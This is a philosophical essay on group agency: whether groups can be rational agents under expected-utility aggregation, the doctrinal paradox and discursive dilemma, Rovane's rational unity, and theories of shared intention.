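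Several commenters on Ngo's argument defended the merged agent. One reply was that the result seems unfair only because we forget what linear utility means. Someone with that utility function is just as happy with an even chance of ten cakes as with five for certain. Suppose Alice and Bob share $12 a week to spend on cakes. Each week one of them pays $1 per cake and the other pays $1.50, and each gets the lower price half the time. An agent that weights them equally spends all the money on whoever has the lower price, so each averages six cakes a week. If they insisted on getting the same number of cakes every week, each would get only 4.8.

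Most people's utility isn't linear in cake, because they value the tenth slice less than the first. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing ten cakes, and each has a utility equal to the square root of the number of cakes they get. Equal weights on their utilities give them five each, while weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give Alice about 6.9 and Bob about 3.1. With utilities like these, the merged agent compromises, and Alice and Bob can bargain over the weights.

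Another commenter argued that the two agents have little choice about the form of the merger. It would be a mistake to settle on one arrangement when another would be better for both. When lotteries are available, any arrangement that avoids this mistake maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. If they can't agree on the weights, they can toss a coin before they merge to decide which expected-utility agent to become, so fairness affects how they form the group but not what the group does afterwards.

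Ngo accepted much of this for ideal bargainers but replied that it depends on trust. Whoever loses the toss has a reason to back out. Alice has to ask Bob what his utilities are, and he may exaggerate how much he would suffer without cake. If Alice takes charge and promises to consider Bob's interests, he has to trust her to keep doing so. Ngo thinks this is why countries put up with the inefficiency of democratic competition. He would rather have people agree on procedures that are safe to follow without trust, such as letting Alice cut the cake and Bob choose a piece. She cuts it evenly because he would take the bigger piece. Ngo builds these procedures into a broader theory he calls coalitional agency.

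Ngo's answer is persuasive about how people should organise themselves when they have reason to distrust one another. But it doesn't show that no group can satisfy the axioms, because a couple who know each other well and keep their promises could merge in the way Harsanyi describes.

### When members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that a group's members agree about the probabilities, but real groups often don't. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) write in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to get them. Savage's version of expected-utility theory is the natural one to use here because it lets each person have their own probabilities.

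Suppose that Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that interest rates will fall this year, and Bob thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. They could make a bet in which Alice gains 10 units of utility and Bob loses 10 if rates fall, and the reverse happens if they don't. A broker charges each of them 1 unit either way. Alice expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1, which is 7. Bob also expects to gain 7, so they both want to bet.

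| | Rates fall | Rates don't fall |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | +9 | −11 |
| Bob | −11 | +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

A group that weights its members equally loses 2 in total whether or not rates fall. It therefore rejects the bet whatever probability it gives to a fall, even though every member wants to take it.

Unequal weights don't solve the problem. Suppose the group gives Alice nine tenths of the weight and Bob one tenth, and adopts Alice's probabilities. It then accepts the bet, with an expected utility of 5.4, but it rejects another deal that both of them want. If rates fall, Alice gains 1 and Bob loses 20; if not, Alice gets nothing and Bob gains 3. Alice's expected utility from this deal is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.7, but the group's is −0.96.

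Hylland and Zeckhauser proved a general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (1979). They assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also assumed that the group holds any belief all its members share, and that it never chooses an option when every member would prefer another. Under these assumptions, the group must take its beliefs from a single member.

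Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, worked out the conditions in Savage's framework. The group and each of its members must satisfy Savage's axioms, and the members must all agree in ranking at least one outcome above another. They must also differ enough in either their probabilities or their utilities. For two people, different probabilities are enough. In a larger group, either no member's probabilities can be a weighted combination of the other members' (with weights that add up to one, though some may be negative), or a similar condition must hold for their utilities.

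What follows depends on the strength of the Pareto condition:

- Under the weak condition, the group prefers one option to another whenever every member does. Then either its probabilities or its utilities must be those of a single member.
- Under the strong condition, the group must also be indifferent when everyone is, and must side with any members who have a preference when the rest are indifferent. Then no such group exists, with one exception. If the members differ enough in their probabilities, they must all have the same utilities, and if they differ enough in their utilities, they must all have the same probabilities.

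Mongin also found that less trivial solutions may exist when the members don't differ in the required way. This could happen if a third person's probabilities always lay exactly halfway between Alice's and Bob's.

The conflict arises because an expected-utility group must use one set of probabilities for everyone's payoffs. Alice and Bob could instead add the 7 that she expects to the 7 that he expects, and accept any deal for which the total is positive. They would then never reject a deal that both of them want. But they would be using a probability of 0.9 for her payoffs and 0.1 for his. If we insist on describing them as a group that gives a fall in rates a probability of one half, we have to say that it cares nine times as much about Alice's payoffs if rates fall as it does if they don't. Savage's axioms forbid this, because they require the value of an outcome to be the same in every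 state. Dietrich cites work by Chambers and Hayashi which shows that groups can respect every unanimous preference if we drop that requirement. (Andrew Critch has developed a related idea for AI systems, in which influence shifts towards members whose predictions come true.)

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Perhaps the group is right to refuse the bet. Alice and Bob both want to take it only because they expect different outcomes, and at least one of them is badly wrong. Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity" and argues that it gives a group no reason to follow its members (*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, 2015, written in 1997).

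Mongin imagines a poor country with old crafts and a peaceful way of life, across a river from a richer and faster-growing neighbour. An international organisation offers to pay for a bridge. Some inhabitants want it because they think it will bring in so many goods and people that customs they consider backward will disappear. The rest want it because they expect the neighbours to take little interest, so that the bridge will make life slightly more convenient without changing it. Everyone wants the bridge, but if they agreed about its effects, they would disagree about whether to build it. Mongin concludes that the organisation should not rely on their unanimity as a reason to pay.

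He starts from the idea that whoever judges for the group needs reasons, and that the members' preferences are not themselves reasons. If the judge may use only the members' preferences and the reasons behind them, conflicting reasons leave the judge with no basis for a decision. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the members' agreement doesn't settle the matter.

Gilboa and colleagues make a similar argument using two gentlemen considering a duel. Each assigns a value of 1 to winning, 0 to not duelling and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each should fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths (about 83 per cent), and each puts his own chance at 85 per cent or more, so both should fight. A group that weights them equally values the duel at −2 whoever wins, which is worse than no duel, so here too its decision doesn't depend on its beliefs about who will win.

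They propose that a group must follow its members only when the members agree on the probabilities of all the outcomes being compared. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. This is Harsanyi's condition applied to Savage's framework, and it removes the impossibility. They prove that a group meets this condition if and only if its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. With equal weights, Alice and Bob as a group would put the chance of a fall in rates at 50 per cent and decline the bet.

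In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler suggest a different restriction, that unanimity should count only if some single belief would justify each member's preference if all the members held it. Alice's side of the bet is worth taking only if the chance of a fall in rates is above 55 per cent, and Bob's only if it is below 45 per cent. No single probability justifies both, so their agreement doesn't count.

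A group that overrules two adults who both want to bet may seem high-handed, and John Broome's *Weighing Goods* helps to explain why. Broome calls the Pareto principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it links what people prefer to what is good for them all. He thinks we should link people's preferences to what ought to happen, as democracy does, or else link what is good for each person to what is good overall. Alice and Bob may have a right to make their bet, even though a group that counts their gains and losses equally correctly expects them to lose 2 overall. So the objection to the Pareto condition is strong if a group's ranking is a judgement about what is good for its members, but weaker if the ranking only records what they have authorised the group to do.

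### Agreeing on probabilities is not enough

Even when members agree about probabilities, their reasons may be incompatible. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each privately draw a ball, look at it and put it back. Suppose that 5 per cent of the balls are white. Someone who has drawn a white ball will think there is only a 5 per cent chance that the other person has too, so the number of white balls drawn is probably one, which is odd. If both people report that an odd number is more likely, anyone who hears both reports can infer that each drew a white ball. The total is therefore two, which is even, so the belief they share is false.

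*Bayesian social aggregation* applies this problem, which Mongin and Pivato call "complementary ignorance", to the proposal that a group should follow its members when they agree on the relevant probabilities. The members may agree only because each lacks information that another has. In the urn case, they could solve the problem by talking. After hearing each other's reports, both would conclude that the number is even, and the group could safely adopt that belief.

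Averaging the members' probabilities also causes problems when new information arrives. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the second gentleman may have a better weapon, and then they learn that he doesn't.

| | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Second has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

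A rational agent who learns that there is no better weapon rules out the last possibility and keeps the ratio between the probabilities of the other two the same. The group should therefore raise the probability that the first gentleman is stronger from 0.50 to 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83. But if each gentleman revises his own probabilities this way and we then average them, the result is 0.72. In Dietrich's example, the group favours the duel at 0.83, where the duel's expected utility is slightly positive, but not at 0.72, where it is negative.

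The order doesn't matter if the group uses a geometric average. For two people, this means multiplying their probabilities for each possibility, taking the square root and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The answer is then 0.80 either way. Dietrich proves that a group whose preferences vary smoothly with its members' can be fully rational in this sense, if it has to respect unanimous indifference only when its members share all their beliefs. Such a group must combine their probabilities geometrically and add up their utilities as Harsanyi did. So on Dietrich's account, a group can be an orthodox rational agent, but it will sometimes reject what all its members want.

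### Groups with beliefs of their own

According to Mongin, most writers respond to the impossibility by keeping the axioms for the group and giving up the Pareto condition. He points out that this choice needs a defence, because the fact that each member ought to satisfy Savage's axioms doesn't show that the group ought to. Dietrich defends it in part by arguing that a group that revises its preferences inconsistently can't carry out stable plans, and that outsiders or its own members can exploit it. But as with the mother and her job offer, the risk of loss gives the group a reason to be coherent and doesn't show that an incoherent group isn't an agent. Alice and Bob could violate Savage's axioms by accepting every deal they both want, and still act together in a way that anyone who knew their beliefs and wants could predict.

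They could also satisfy the axioms without basing the group's preferences on their own. Suppose they are the trustees of a pension fund. The fund's rules set its objective, which is to pay the pensions it has promised at the lowest risk, and the trustees have agreed to use an actuary's probabilities. The actuary puts the chance of a fall in interest rates at 60 per cent, which neither of them believes. The fund may then have a single probability function and a single utility function, and invest accordingly. It may reject investments that both trustees would choose with their own money. That violates the Pareto condition, but the Pareto condition isn't one of the axioms. (The trustees may still find it hard to keep the fund's judgements consistent if they vote on each one separately, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.)

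Economists routinely treat households, firms and governments as rational agents without modelling the people in them. This can't safely be justified by assuming that the group's preferences come from its members' preferences and respect every unanimous one. The impossibility theorems show that when members hold different beliefs, group preferences formed this way usually can't satisfy the expected-utility axioms. The pension fund is not a counterexample to any of these theorems, because it didn't form its preferences that way.

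## Group agents and the demand for rational unity

A pension fund's rules can give it a utility function, but they don't settle whether the fund is an agent or only a tool its trustees use. Under the definition in List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the fund must have beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on both to be an agent. In List's example, he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it.

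The pension fund seems to qualify as an agent. Its accounts and its actuary's forecasts represent the state of the markets, its rules set an objective, and it acts by buying and selling. A dog and a chess program also qualify, and none of the three has to maximise anything to do so. Some groups do come close to maximising. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested agent better than any human being does.

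List argues against treating the fund's "beliefs" as only a figure of speech. He points out that economists explain what firms do, and scholars of international relations explain what states do, by attributing beliefs and goals to the firm or the state itself. If we can't explain something's behaviour without attributing a property to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking it really has that property. Physicists have the same kind of grounds for believing in electromagnetic fields.

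This argument covers only groups whose behaviour we can't explain without treating them as agents. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment aren't an agent. In List's view, neither are workers on strike or villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, because the agents in those cases are still the individuals. A group can be an agent even if its members disagree. A firm's directors may quarrel constantly about strategy while the firm pursues profit in a way its competitors can predict. But the firm's decisions have to fit together reasonably well, and voting can produce decisions that don't, even when every voter is consistent.

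### Three judges and a contract

Suppose three judges hear a customer's lawsuit against a builder for breach of contract. The builder is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did he break its terms? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Ames | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Birch | Yes | No | No |
| Judge Cole | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

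Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. If each judge is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on the first two questions, this happens in 6 of the 64 cases, or about one in eleven. On a very large court the figure would approach one in four, because both premises would win majorities a quarter of the time, while the judges who accepted both would almost never form a majority.

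The same thing can happen when either of two grounds is enough. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a defendant who should get a new trial if the first court used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced him to confess. One judge thinks only the first happened, another only the second, and the third neither. Two of the three would grant the retrial, although a majority rejects each ground.

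Lawyers know this as the doctrinal paradox. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the general version the discursive dilemma and argues that any group that avows purposes will face it. The conflicting votes can take place on different days. Suppose Alice and Bob have a fellow trustee, Dan. Alice wants to freeze contributions to the fund, raise pensions and pay for the increase with riskier investments. Bob would freeze contributions and leave pensions alone, while Dan would raise both. If the three vote on contributions in January, on pensions in March and on investments in June, they will freeze contributions, raise pensions and reject the riskier investments needed to pay for the increase.

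### Why another voting rule doesn't help

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When the questions before a group are logically connected like these, no rule for turning the members' judgments into the group's can meet all of the following conditions.

- It works for every combination of consistent views that the members might hold.
- It counts every member equally.
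- It treats every statement alike, so that whether the group accepts a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for each.
- It always gives the group an answer to every question, and the answers are consistent.

The builder's case proves this for a court of three. Exactly two judges support each of three statements: that the contract was valid, that the builder broke its terms and that he isn't liable. A rule that counts judges equally and treats statements alike must therefore accept all three or reject all three. It can't accept them all, because they contradict one another. If it rejects them all, the court holds that the contract was invalid and that the builder is liable under it.

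The theorem resembles Arrow's, but it concerns yes-or-no judgments rather than rankings. It does not use utilities or probabilities, so it applies to groups that never try to maximise anything.

A court can avoid this inconsistency by requiring a larger majority. Every judge has to reject at least one of the three statements, so a court that accepts only what more than two thirds of its judges support can never accept all three. But this court would then accept none of them and could not give a ruling. The threshold also has to rise with the number of statements that can't all be true together. Ten such statements may each have the support of 90 per cent of a group, if each tenth of its members rejects a different one.

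### Judgments that most members reject

A court can instead give some statements priority over others. Under a premise-based procedure, the judges vote on whether the contract was valid and whether the builder broke it, and the verdict follows by logic. The court then finds the builder liable, although Birch and Cole both think he isn't. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote on the verdict itself, and the builder wins. But the court then has to deny that the contract was valid or that he broke it, and the votes don't show which. Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, points out that a group that decides this way fails to form beliefs we would expect an agent to have.

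Pettit prefers a less mechanical remedy, in which the members take straw polls, notice when the results conflict and discuss which judgment to give up. In June the trustees would review their decisions from January and March. Bob might then vote for the riskier investments, even though he still thinks them unwise, because the fund has to find the money it promised.

Under either the premise-based procedure or Bob's kind of compromise, the group can reach a judgment that most of its members reject. List and Pettit take this to show that a group can have a mind of its own, though they still think that a group consists only of its members and the way they are organised. The court's verdict depends entirely on the judges' votes, but we can't discover it by asking the judges whether the builder is liable.

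*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend, 2013) raises a puzzle about how such a group gets started. On Pettit's account, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but undertaking something seems to require already being an agent. A likely answer is that each member can do it separately. Alice, Bob and Dan can each agree to let earlier decisions constrain later ones, and the fund's reasoning begins when they keep to the agreement.

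Pettit (2023) adds conditions that concern outsiders. He distinguishes five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing purposes, the members' acquiescence, the authorising of a voice to speak for the group, the construction of that voice, and a capacity for commitment. According to *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, we can recognise some agents by how they cope with their physical surroundings, but in practice only a group's dealings with other agents can establish that it is an agent. A bank that lends to the pension fund needs to know that the fund will stand by what its representative signs. This helps explain why consistency matters so much for groups. If the fund's June decision could contradict its March one, the bank could not rely on its promises.

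### Unity as a commitment

In *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane (1997) argues that there is a person wherever there is a commitment to achieving overall rational unity within one point of view. Many human beings could therefore together make up one person, and one human being could contain several persons.

In later work, Carol Rovane explains that an agent with this commitment tries to remove contradictions from its beliefs, decide which of its values matter most, identify its options and work out what would be best given everything it thinks. It may often fail, or act without deliberating at all, but it still has the commitment if it accepts such failures as grounds for criticising itself.

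Rovane's main example is her own department at Columbia University, which had to decide what to require of its doctoral students. Some members wanted two foreign languages, some wanted one, some wanted serious logic, and Rovane wanted only a dissertation. If they had voted on each requirement separately, the results might not have fitted together. They could have voted on complete packages instead, but people might have chosen the winning package for quite different reasons. If a student had then asked why she had to learn German, the department could only have told her how the vote had gone.

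The alternative was to work out what followed from all the considerations together. A language requirement may be useless unless the standard is high, for instance, but a high standard takes time away from philosophy. And if a low standard is useless for languages, the department has to ask whether the same is true of logic. Rovane would have ignored these questions if she had been in charge, but during the meeting she helped to answer them. She holds that this part of her thinking belonged to the department's point of view and not to her own.

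She finds the same method in the Manhattan Project. The army wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for secrecy. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, insisted that they meet, and asked them to come without conclusions to defend so that they could work out together what their findings meant.

Rovane's standard is easier to meet than the expected-utility axioms in one respect, because an agent has to aim at unity but doesn't have to achieve it. A department with contradictory requirements still qualifies if it treats the contradiction as its own problem to solve. The standard is harder to meet in another respect. When Ruth and Sam chose how to spend their evening by adding up their utilities, they satisfied every axiom as a group. But if someone asked the pair why they had gone for a walk, they could only report the total. Rovane thinks a group whose decisions merely combine its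 members' views has no reasons of its own, so Ruth and Sam would probably not count as a single agent.

### Agents smaller than a human being

Rovane's version of the demand for unity can favour groups over individuals, the opposite of what critics of the expected-utility model usually fear. A human being may fail to meet her demand even if her department meets it by deliberating as she describes.

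On Rovane's account, everyone starts life without a commitment to rational unity, as what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a "wanton", someone who acts on impulse and doesn't care which impulse it is. Children begin to unify their thinking when they take on projects that need it, such as saving up for something or training for a sport. Projects like a career or a family may later extend this unity over a whole life, but nothing in human biology guarantees it. Rovane describes a girl who lives in a very traditional immigrant home in New York and attends an elite public high school. She may reason from one set of concerns at home and another at school, without ever trying to reconcile them. In that case, Rovane says, there may literally be two agents in one human being.

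Christine Korsgaard agrees that agents have to unify themselves, but she thinks each human being must do so as a single agent because each has only one body to act with. Rovane answers with the example of patients in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In special laboratory conditions these patients' movements become uncoordinated, but they keep trying to coordinate them without deciding to. Many animals also coordinate their movements without being able to reflect on their reasons. Bodily coordination is therefore different from a commitment to make one's beliefs and values agree.

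This seems right, but Korsgaard's point has some force when the projects conflict. If the school play falls on the night of a cousin's wedding, the girl can attend only one of them. Rovane could say that the two agents have to bargain over the use of a body, as two neighbours might over a shared car. Most people would say that the girl has to make up her mind and should apologise for missing the other event. She counts as two agents only under a strict standard of unity. On the looser definition of agency, she is one agent as long as we can predict her well by treating her as someone who cares about both her family and her school.

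### Do the members remain whole agents?

List and Pettit hold that human beings are natural persons, who remain individual agents whatever groups they join. Rovane thinks this makes their position unstable. If the court is really an agent, the reasoning that leads it to find the builder liable belongs to the court's point of view. But that reasoning takes place in the judges' heads, and Birch doesn't accept its conclusion. If everything in her head belonged to a single point of view, she would have to reconcile the court's conclusion with her own, but she feels no need to. Rovane concludes that Birch's own point of view covers only part of her mental life, and in this sense is smaller than human size.

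She allows one possible exception, a political community imagined by Jean-Jacques Rousseau that exists only to protect its citizens' lives and liberty. Each citizen could pursue the community's purpose as a means to her own ends, so she would not be divided between the two. This model doesn't fit an orchestra, which exists to make music, or a court, which exists to apply the law.

List and Pettit could answer that reasoning from a premise doesn't require believing it. When Birch writes the court's judgment, she can consistently believe both that its findings imply the builder is liable and that one of those findings is mistaken. The same reasoning can be something Birch does and part of something the court does, just as one goal can be a striker's first of the season and her team's third of the afternoon.

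Rovane's account of the department gives this answer some support. She says she went along with its deliberations because she thought it better for the department to exist, and to decide rationally, than for her to dictate to it. That judgment covers both her view and the department's. The scientists who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience must also have weighed the project's aims against other things they cared about. Rovane replies that resignations often leave a group free to carry on behaving badly, and that focusing on individual consciences distracts us from holding the group responsible. This is a good argument for holding groups responsible, but it doesn't show that the scientists had stopped being whole agents.

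So List and Pettit can defend their combination of views if they accept a modest idea of wholeness. Birch then only needs a point of view from which she can decide whether to remain a judge. She doesn't have to make the court's conclusions agree with her own, though Rovane's strict unity would require that of a single agent.

### Is the group redundant?

Other critics doubt that group agents exist. In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), Pettit distinguishes and rejects three such views: that talk of group agency is metaphor, that the agency really belongs to particular individuals, and that social theory can do without group agents.

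The philosopher Kirk Ludwig has worked out in detail how individuals alone could explain everything that groups do. On his analysis, "we carried the sofa upstairs" means that there was an event of the sofa's going upstairs to which each of us, and nobody else, contributed. The sentence refers to several agents and one event, but not to a group agent. Institutions need more explanation, because a court can rule through people who joined it at different times, and a lawyer can sign a contract on a firm's behalf. Ludwig explains these cases by roles, and by an agreement that what the holders of certain roles do will count as a ruling or a signature.

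Stoutland (2008) argues that we can legitimately ascribe intentions and beliefs to many groups as such, and objects to an individualist bias in accounts that ascribe them only to a group's members. In the builder's case, the court holds that the builder is liable, although most of its members don't. Ludwig can reply that the members have agreed to let their votes on the premises determine what counts as the court's view, and this seems a fair description of how a court works. But this reduction removes the group agent only if it also makes the group's beliefs unnecessary for explanation, and a court, like Dennett's chess program, may be easier to predict from its goals than from its parts.

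Moen accepts Dennett's test of agency, as List and Pettit do, but argues that groups often fail it. A procedure that makes a group consistent may also give its members reasons to lie. Suppose Birch cares more about the verdict than about the premises. If she votes honestly under the premise-based procedure, the court will find the builder liable, which she thinks unjust. She therefore votes that the contract was invalid, although she believes it was valid. Cole votes the same way, so the builder wins.

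The court has now declared a contract invalid even though two of its three judges believe it is valid. If those two are right, the court has formed a false belief although most of its members knew the truth. Someone who thought of the court as an agent weighing the evidence would have expected the opposite ruling, but could have predicted this one by knowing what Birch wanted. Moen concludes that treating groups as agents is reliable only under ideal circumstances, and that otherwise we should look at the members.

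The court could remove Birch's motive by voting only on the verdict. A judge who cares only about the verdict would then have no reason to lie, but the court could no longer give reasons for its decisions. So the procedure that makes the court look most like a reasoner also encourages this kind of manipulation.

A defender of group agents can also point out that people form false beliefs because of what they want. A man who persuades himself that his cough is nothing serious is still an agent. Moen has to show that group beliefs go wrong more often than individual ones, or in a way that makes it useless to treat the group as having them. Whether they do depends partly on what the group does afterwards. If the court treats its finding as a precedent, lawyers in later cases will predict its rulings from what it declared, and Birch's private opinion won't help them. If the judges vote tactically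 every time and ignore their precedents, lawyers should base their predictions on the individual judges.

The answer will therefore differ from group to group. It may be practical to predict the ruling of a three-judge court by counting its judges' likely votes. But nobody could predict whether a large firm would raise its prices by studying the wishes of every employee, and most of those wishes would be irrelevant. Moen also recognises that his argument requires a difference between groups and individuals. If people also consisted of several agents, he would have to explain why we should look past the group but not past the person.

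### Keeping oneself in existence

By Dennett's test, something is an agent if treating it as one helps an observer. Supporters of the enactive approach, which understands minds by studying how living things sustain themselves, think an agent has to mark itself off from its surroundings whether or not anyone is watching. A cell, for example, maintains its own boundary and dies if it stops, whereas a desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workspace only because somebody finds it useful to group them.

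Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, argues that this does not exclude groups, even though they have no membrane or skin. He calls a system autonomous if the processes that make it up actively produce and sustain it, and if it runs down or fails when any of them stops. The parts don't have to touch. A firm replaces its staff, much as an animal constantly replaces the matter in its body. Apple carried on much as before when Steve Jobs died, because he had only filled a role in it. A firm's customers are not part of the firm, though it can't survive without them, just as an animal's food supply is not part of the animal.

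Lewis-Martin counts corporations, political parties, charities and universities as genuine group agents. He excludes reading groups, groups of friends and romantic couples, which he thinks are only people who share intentions. Talk of what "the people" want or "the market" demands is only shorthand for a pattern in what many individuals do. He sees strikes as evidence for the distinction, since employees would have no reason to strike against a firm whose aims were their own.

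His standard would exclude some things that meet List's definition, such as a chess program, which does nothing to keep itself running. It may also exclude the three judges as a group, because a government appoints and pays them, so perhaps the state is the agent and the court is one of its organs. But it isn't obvious why self-maintenance should matter so much to having beliefs and goals. A pension fund closed to new members will cease to exist once it has paid its last pensioner, yet it may invest skilfully until then. The enactive criterion explains well how a group lasts and where its boundaries are, but it seems less suited to deciding whether a group that already has clear boundaries is acting for reasons.

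### Groups with no way to decide

Firms, courts and universities fit all these theories of agency fairly well. The theories are most likely to exclude groups without a settled way of making decisions, such as families, social movements and peoples without a government.

A family may need no formal procedure. Suppose the mother with the job offer talks it over with her husband and son across several dinners. They consider the salary, the boy's school and a grandmother who lives nearby, and they decide to stay. Nobody votes, but they have pooled their reasons much as Rovane's department did, and if the employer repeats the offer, they will have an answer and a reason for it. By her standard they could be one agent, at least for this decision. Another family may never discuss anything, and then its members' separate wishes explain whatever happens, so a theory should neither count all families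 as agents nor exclude them all.

A movement is a harder case. If half a million people stop buying from a supermarket because it underpays farmers, they want the same thing and their combined action may well succeed, but we can explain it by what each of them wants. They don't form an agent, because if the supermarket offered half the increase they asked for, some would accept, others would refuse, and nobody could accept for them all. If they elect a committee and follow its decisions, the movement can make a bargain and keep it, but it will then have to overrule those who wanted to hold out, as the court overruled Birch and Cole.

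Many peoples share a language, a history and a way of life without any body that decides for all of them. Such a people is not an agent on List's definition or Pettit's. It may still be important and have claims on others, just as babies have interests that other people must respect even though they can't make contracts. The definitions also don't imply that individuals come first, since Menkiti's view that a community makes its members into persons could be true of a community that never decides anything as a body.

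In practice, outsiders may deal only with groups that look like agents to them. A mining company that wants a people's consent to dig on their land will look for someone who can sign. If the people make decisions like this slowly, through many separate meetings, the company may conclude that they have no procedure and pick out one leader to deal with. That leader's signature will then count as the consent of thousands of people who never authorised him to give it.

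## Acting together without becoming one agent

Jack and Sue set out together on a walk along a river, waiting for each other at the stiles. After a mile, Jack turns down a side path and leaves without a word. Sue can complain about this, which she could not do if they were strangers who happened to be walking at the same pace. She and Jack were doing something together, although nobody would call them a group agent like a court or a pension fund.

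Belonging to a group agent is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of a graduate student in physics. The United States funds his research to win the space race. The country may be an agent, and the student is part of it, but he only wants to advance his career and pay his mortgage. Jack and Sue were not part of a group agent, but each was committed to the walk.

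People can make the same movements whether they are acting together or separately. In an example from the philosopher John Searle, it starts to rain in a park and people run separately to the same shelter. A troupe of dancers could make exactly the same movements as part of a performance, and they would be acting together. Searle concluded that the difference lies in what people intend.

### Three accounts of the walk

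Expected-utility theory doesn't mention intentions, so any account of shared intention adds something to it. Michael Bratman's adds the least. On his view, Jack and Sue each intend that they walk together, and each intends to fit in with the other's plans. These are the same kind of intentions that Sue uses to plan her own week, which she already has to keep consistent. Once she intends to fit her plans to Jack's, she has to keep them consistent with his as well. On this view, two people who intend to paint a house together don't yet share an intention if one insists on green and the other on purple.

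Bratman also requires all this to be common knowledge among the participants. In *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, Roelofs describes five friends who would each like the whole group to go to the bar, but who all stay at home because none of them knows that the others want to go.

Searle thinks no combination of ordinary intentions is enough for acting together. He imagines business school graduates who believe that selfishness benefits everyone, and who each pursue their own profit as their part in helping humanity. They may all know this about one another, but they aren't acting together. (Bratman could reply that they don't try to fit in with one another's plans.) Searle therefore adds a basic kind of intention of the form "we are walking", which each person has in her own head.

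Such an intention doesn't depend on what anyone else is thinking. A passer-by can intend "we are pushing this car" when the man beside her is only stretching his calves against it. Sue's intention could likewise continue after Jack has gone, until she notices. This account describes her side of the walk well, but it doesn't explain what Jack owes her, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle doesn't say how the two people's intentions have to be related.

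Margaret Gilbert, who made the example of Jack and Sue well known, adds a joint commitment. Jack and Sue create it by openly showing that they are ready to walk together, and neither can cancel it alone. Jack is therefore still committed as he disappears down the path. Sue is entitled to call him back and tell him off, and only she can release him.

### May Jack leave?

Gilbert's account best explains why Sue is entitled to complain and another walker who saw Jack leave is not. But it also implies that Jack needed Sue's agreement to end the walk, even if he told her he was tired. Most people would think that telling her was enough, and that what he did wrong was leave without saying anything.

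Bratman can explain this with an ordinary moral principle from T. M. Scanlon's work on promising. If you deliberately lead someone to expect you to do something, you should do it. Jack led Sue to expect his company, and he could at least have warned her that he was about to leave. Abraham Roth suggests a compromise in which people who act together have commitments to one another, but each may revise the plan when circumstances change. The others should then go along with the change unless they think it is a mistake.

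Bratman also argues that people can act together without being obliged to. Suppose a pillager and a plunderer are raiding a village, and the plunderer is too lazy to search properly for loot. The pillager can't hold him to account, because nobody can be obliged to plunder. Gilbert replies that the plunderer does have an obligation of a special, non-moral kind, and that he would have it even if the pillager had forced him to take part. This makes her view consistent, but then it is hard to see why the plunderer should care about the obligation.

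The accounts also differ about what happens if Jack and Sue each privately decide not to go on to the mill but are too polite to say so. Gilbert thinks they still jointly intend to reach it. Roelofs disagrees, because only their commitment to each other remains. He seems to be right for the purpose of predicting what they will do, since the walk will end as soon as either of them mentions the time.

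### "I will if you will"

David Velleman pointed out a difficulty for Bratman's account. People can intend only what they think is up to them. Sue has a say in whether she and Jack go for a walk, so it isn't up to Jack, and it seems he can't intend that they walk.

Bratman answers that Jack can intend that they walk if he has good reason to expect that Sue will want to, just as someone can intend to work on his tan this afternoon if he has good reason to expect sun. Velleman's own solution is for each of them to intend to walk if the other does. But these conditional intentions might not settle anything, because both people can stay at home without failing to do what they intended.

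Game theorists face the same problem in a simple game called Hi-Lo. Suppose Jack had only taken a wrong turn. He and Sue have lost each other, their phones are dead, and each can wait at the pub or the car park. Meeting at the pub would be worth 2 to each of them, and meeting at the car park would be worth 1.

| | Sue goes to the pub | Sue goes to the car park |
|---|---|---|
| Jack goes to the pub | 2 each | 0 each |
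| Jack goes to the car park | 0 each | 1 each |

Jack and Sue should obviously both go to the pub, but this is surprisingly hard to derive from the standard theory. Let *p* be the probability Jack assigns to Sue going to the pub. Going there is worth 2*p* to him and going to the car park is worth 1 − *p*, so he should choose the pub if *p* is above one third. But Sue's choice depends on where she expects him to go, which depends on where he expects her to go, and so on. If each were sure that the other would go to the car park, they would both be right to go there. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium, which means that neither person could do better by changing their choice alone.

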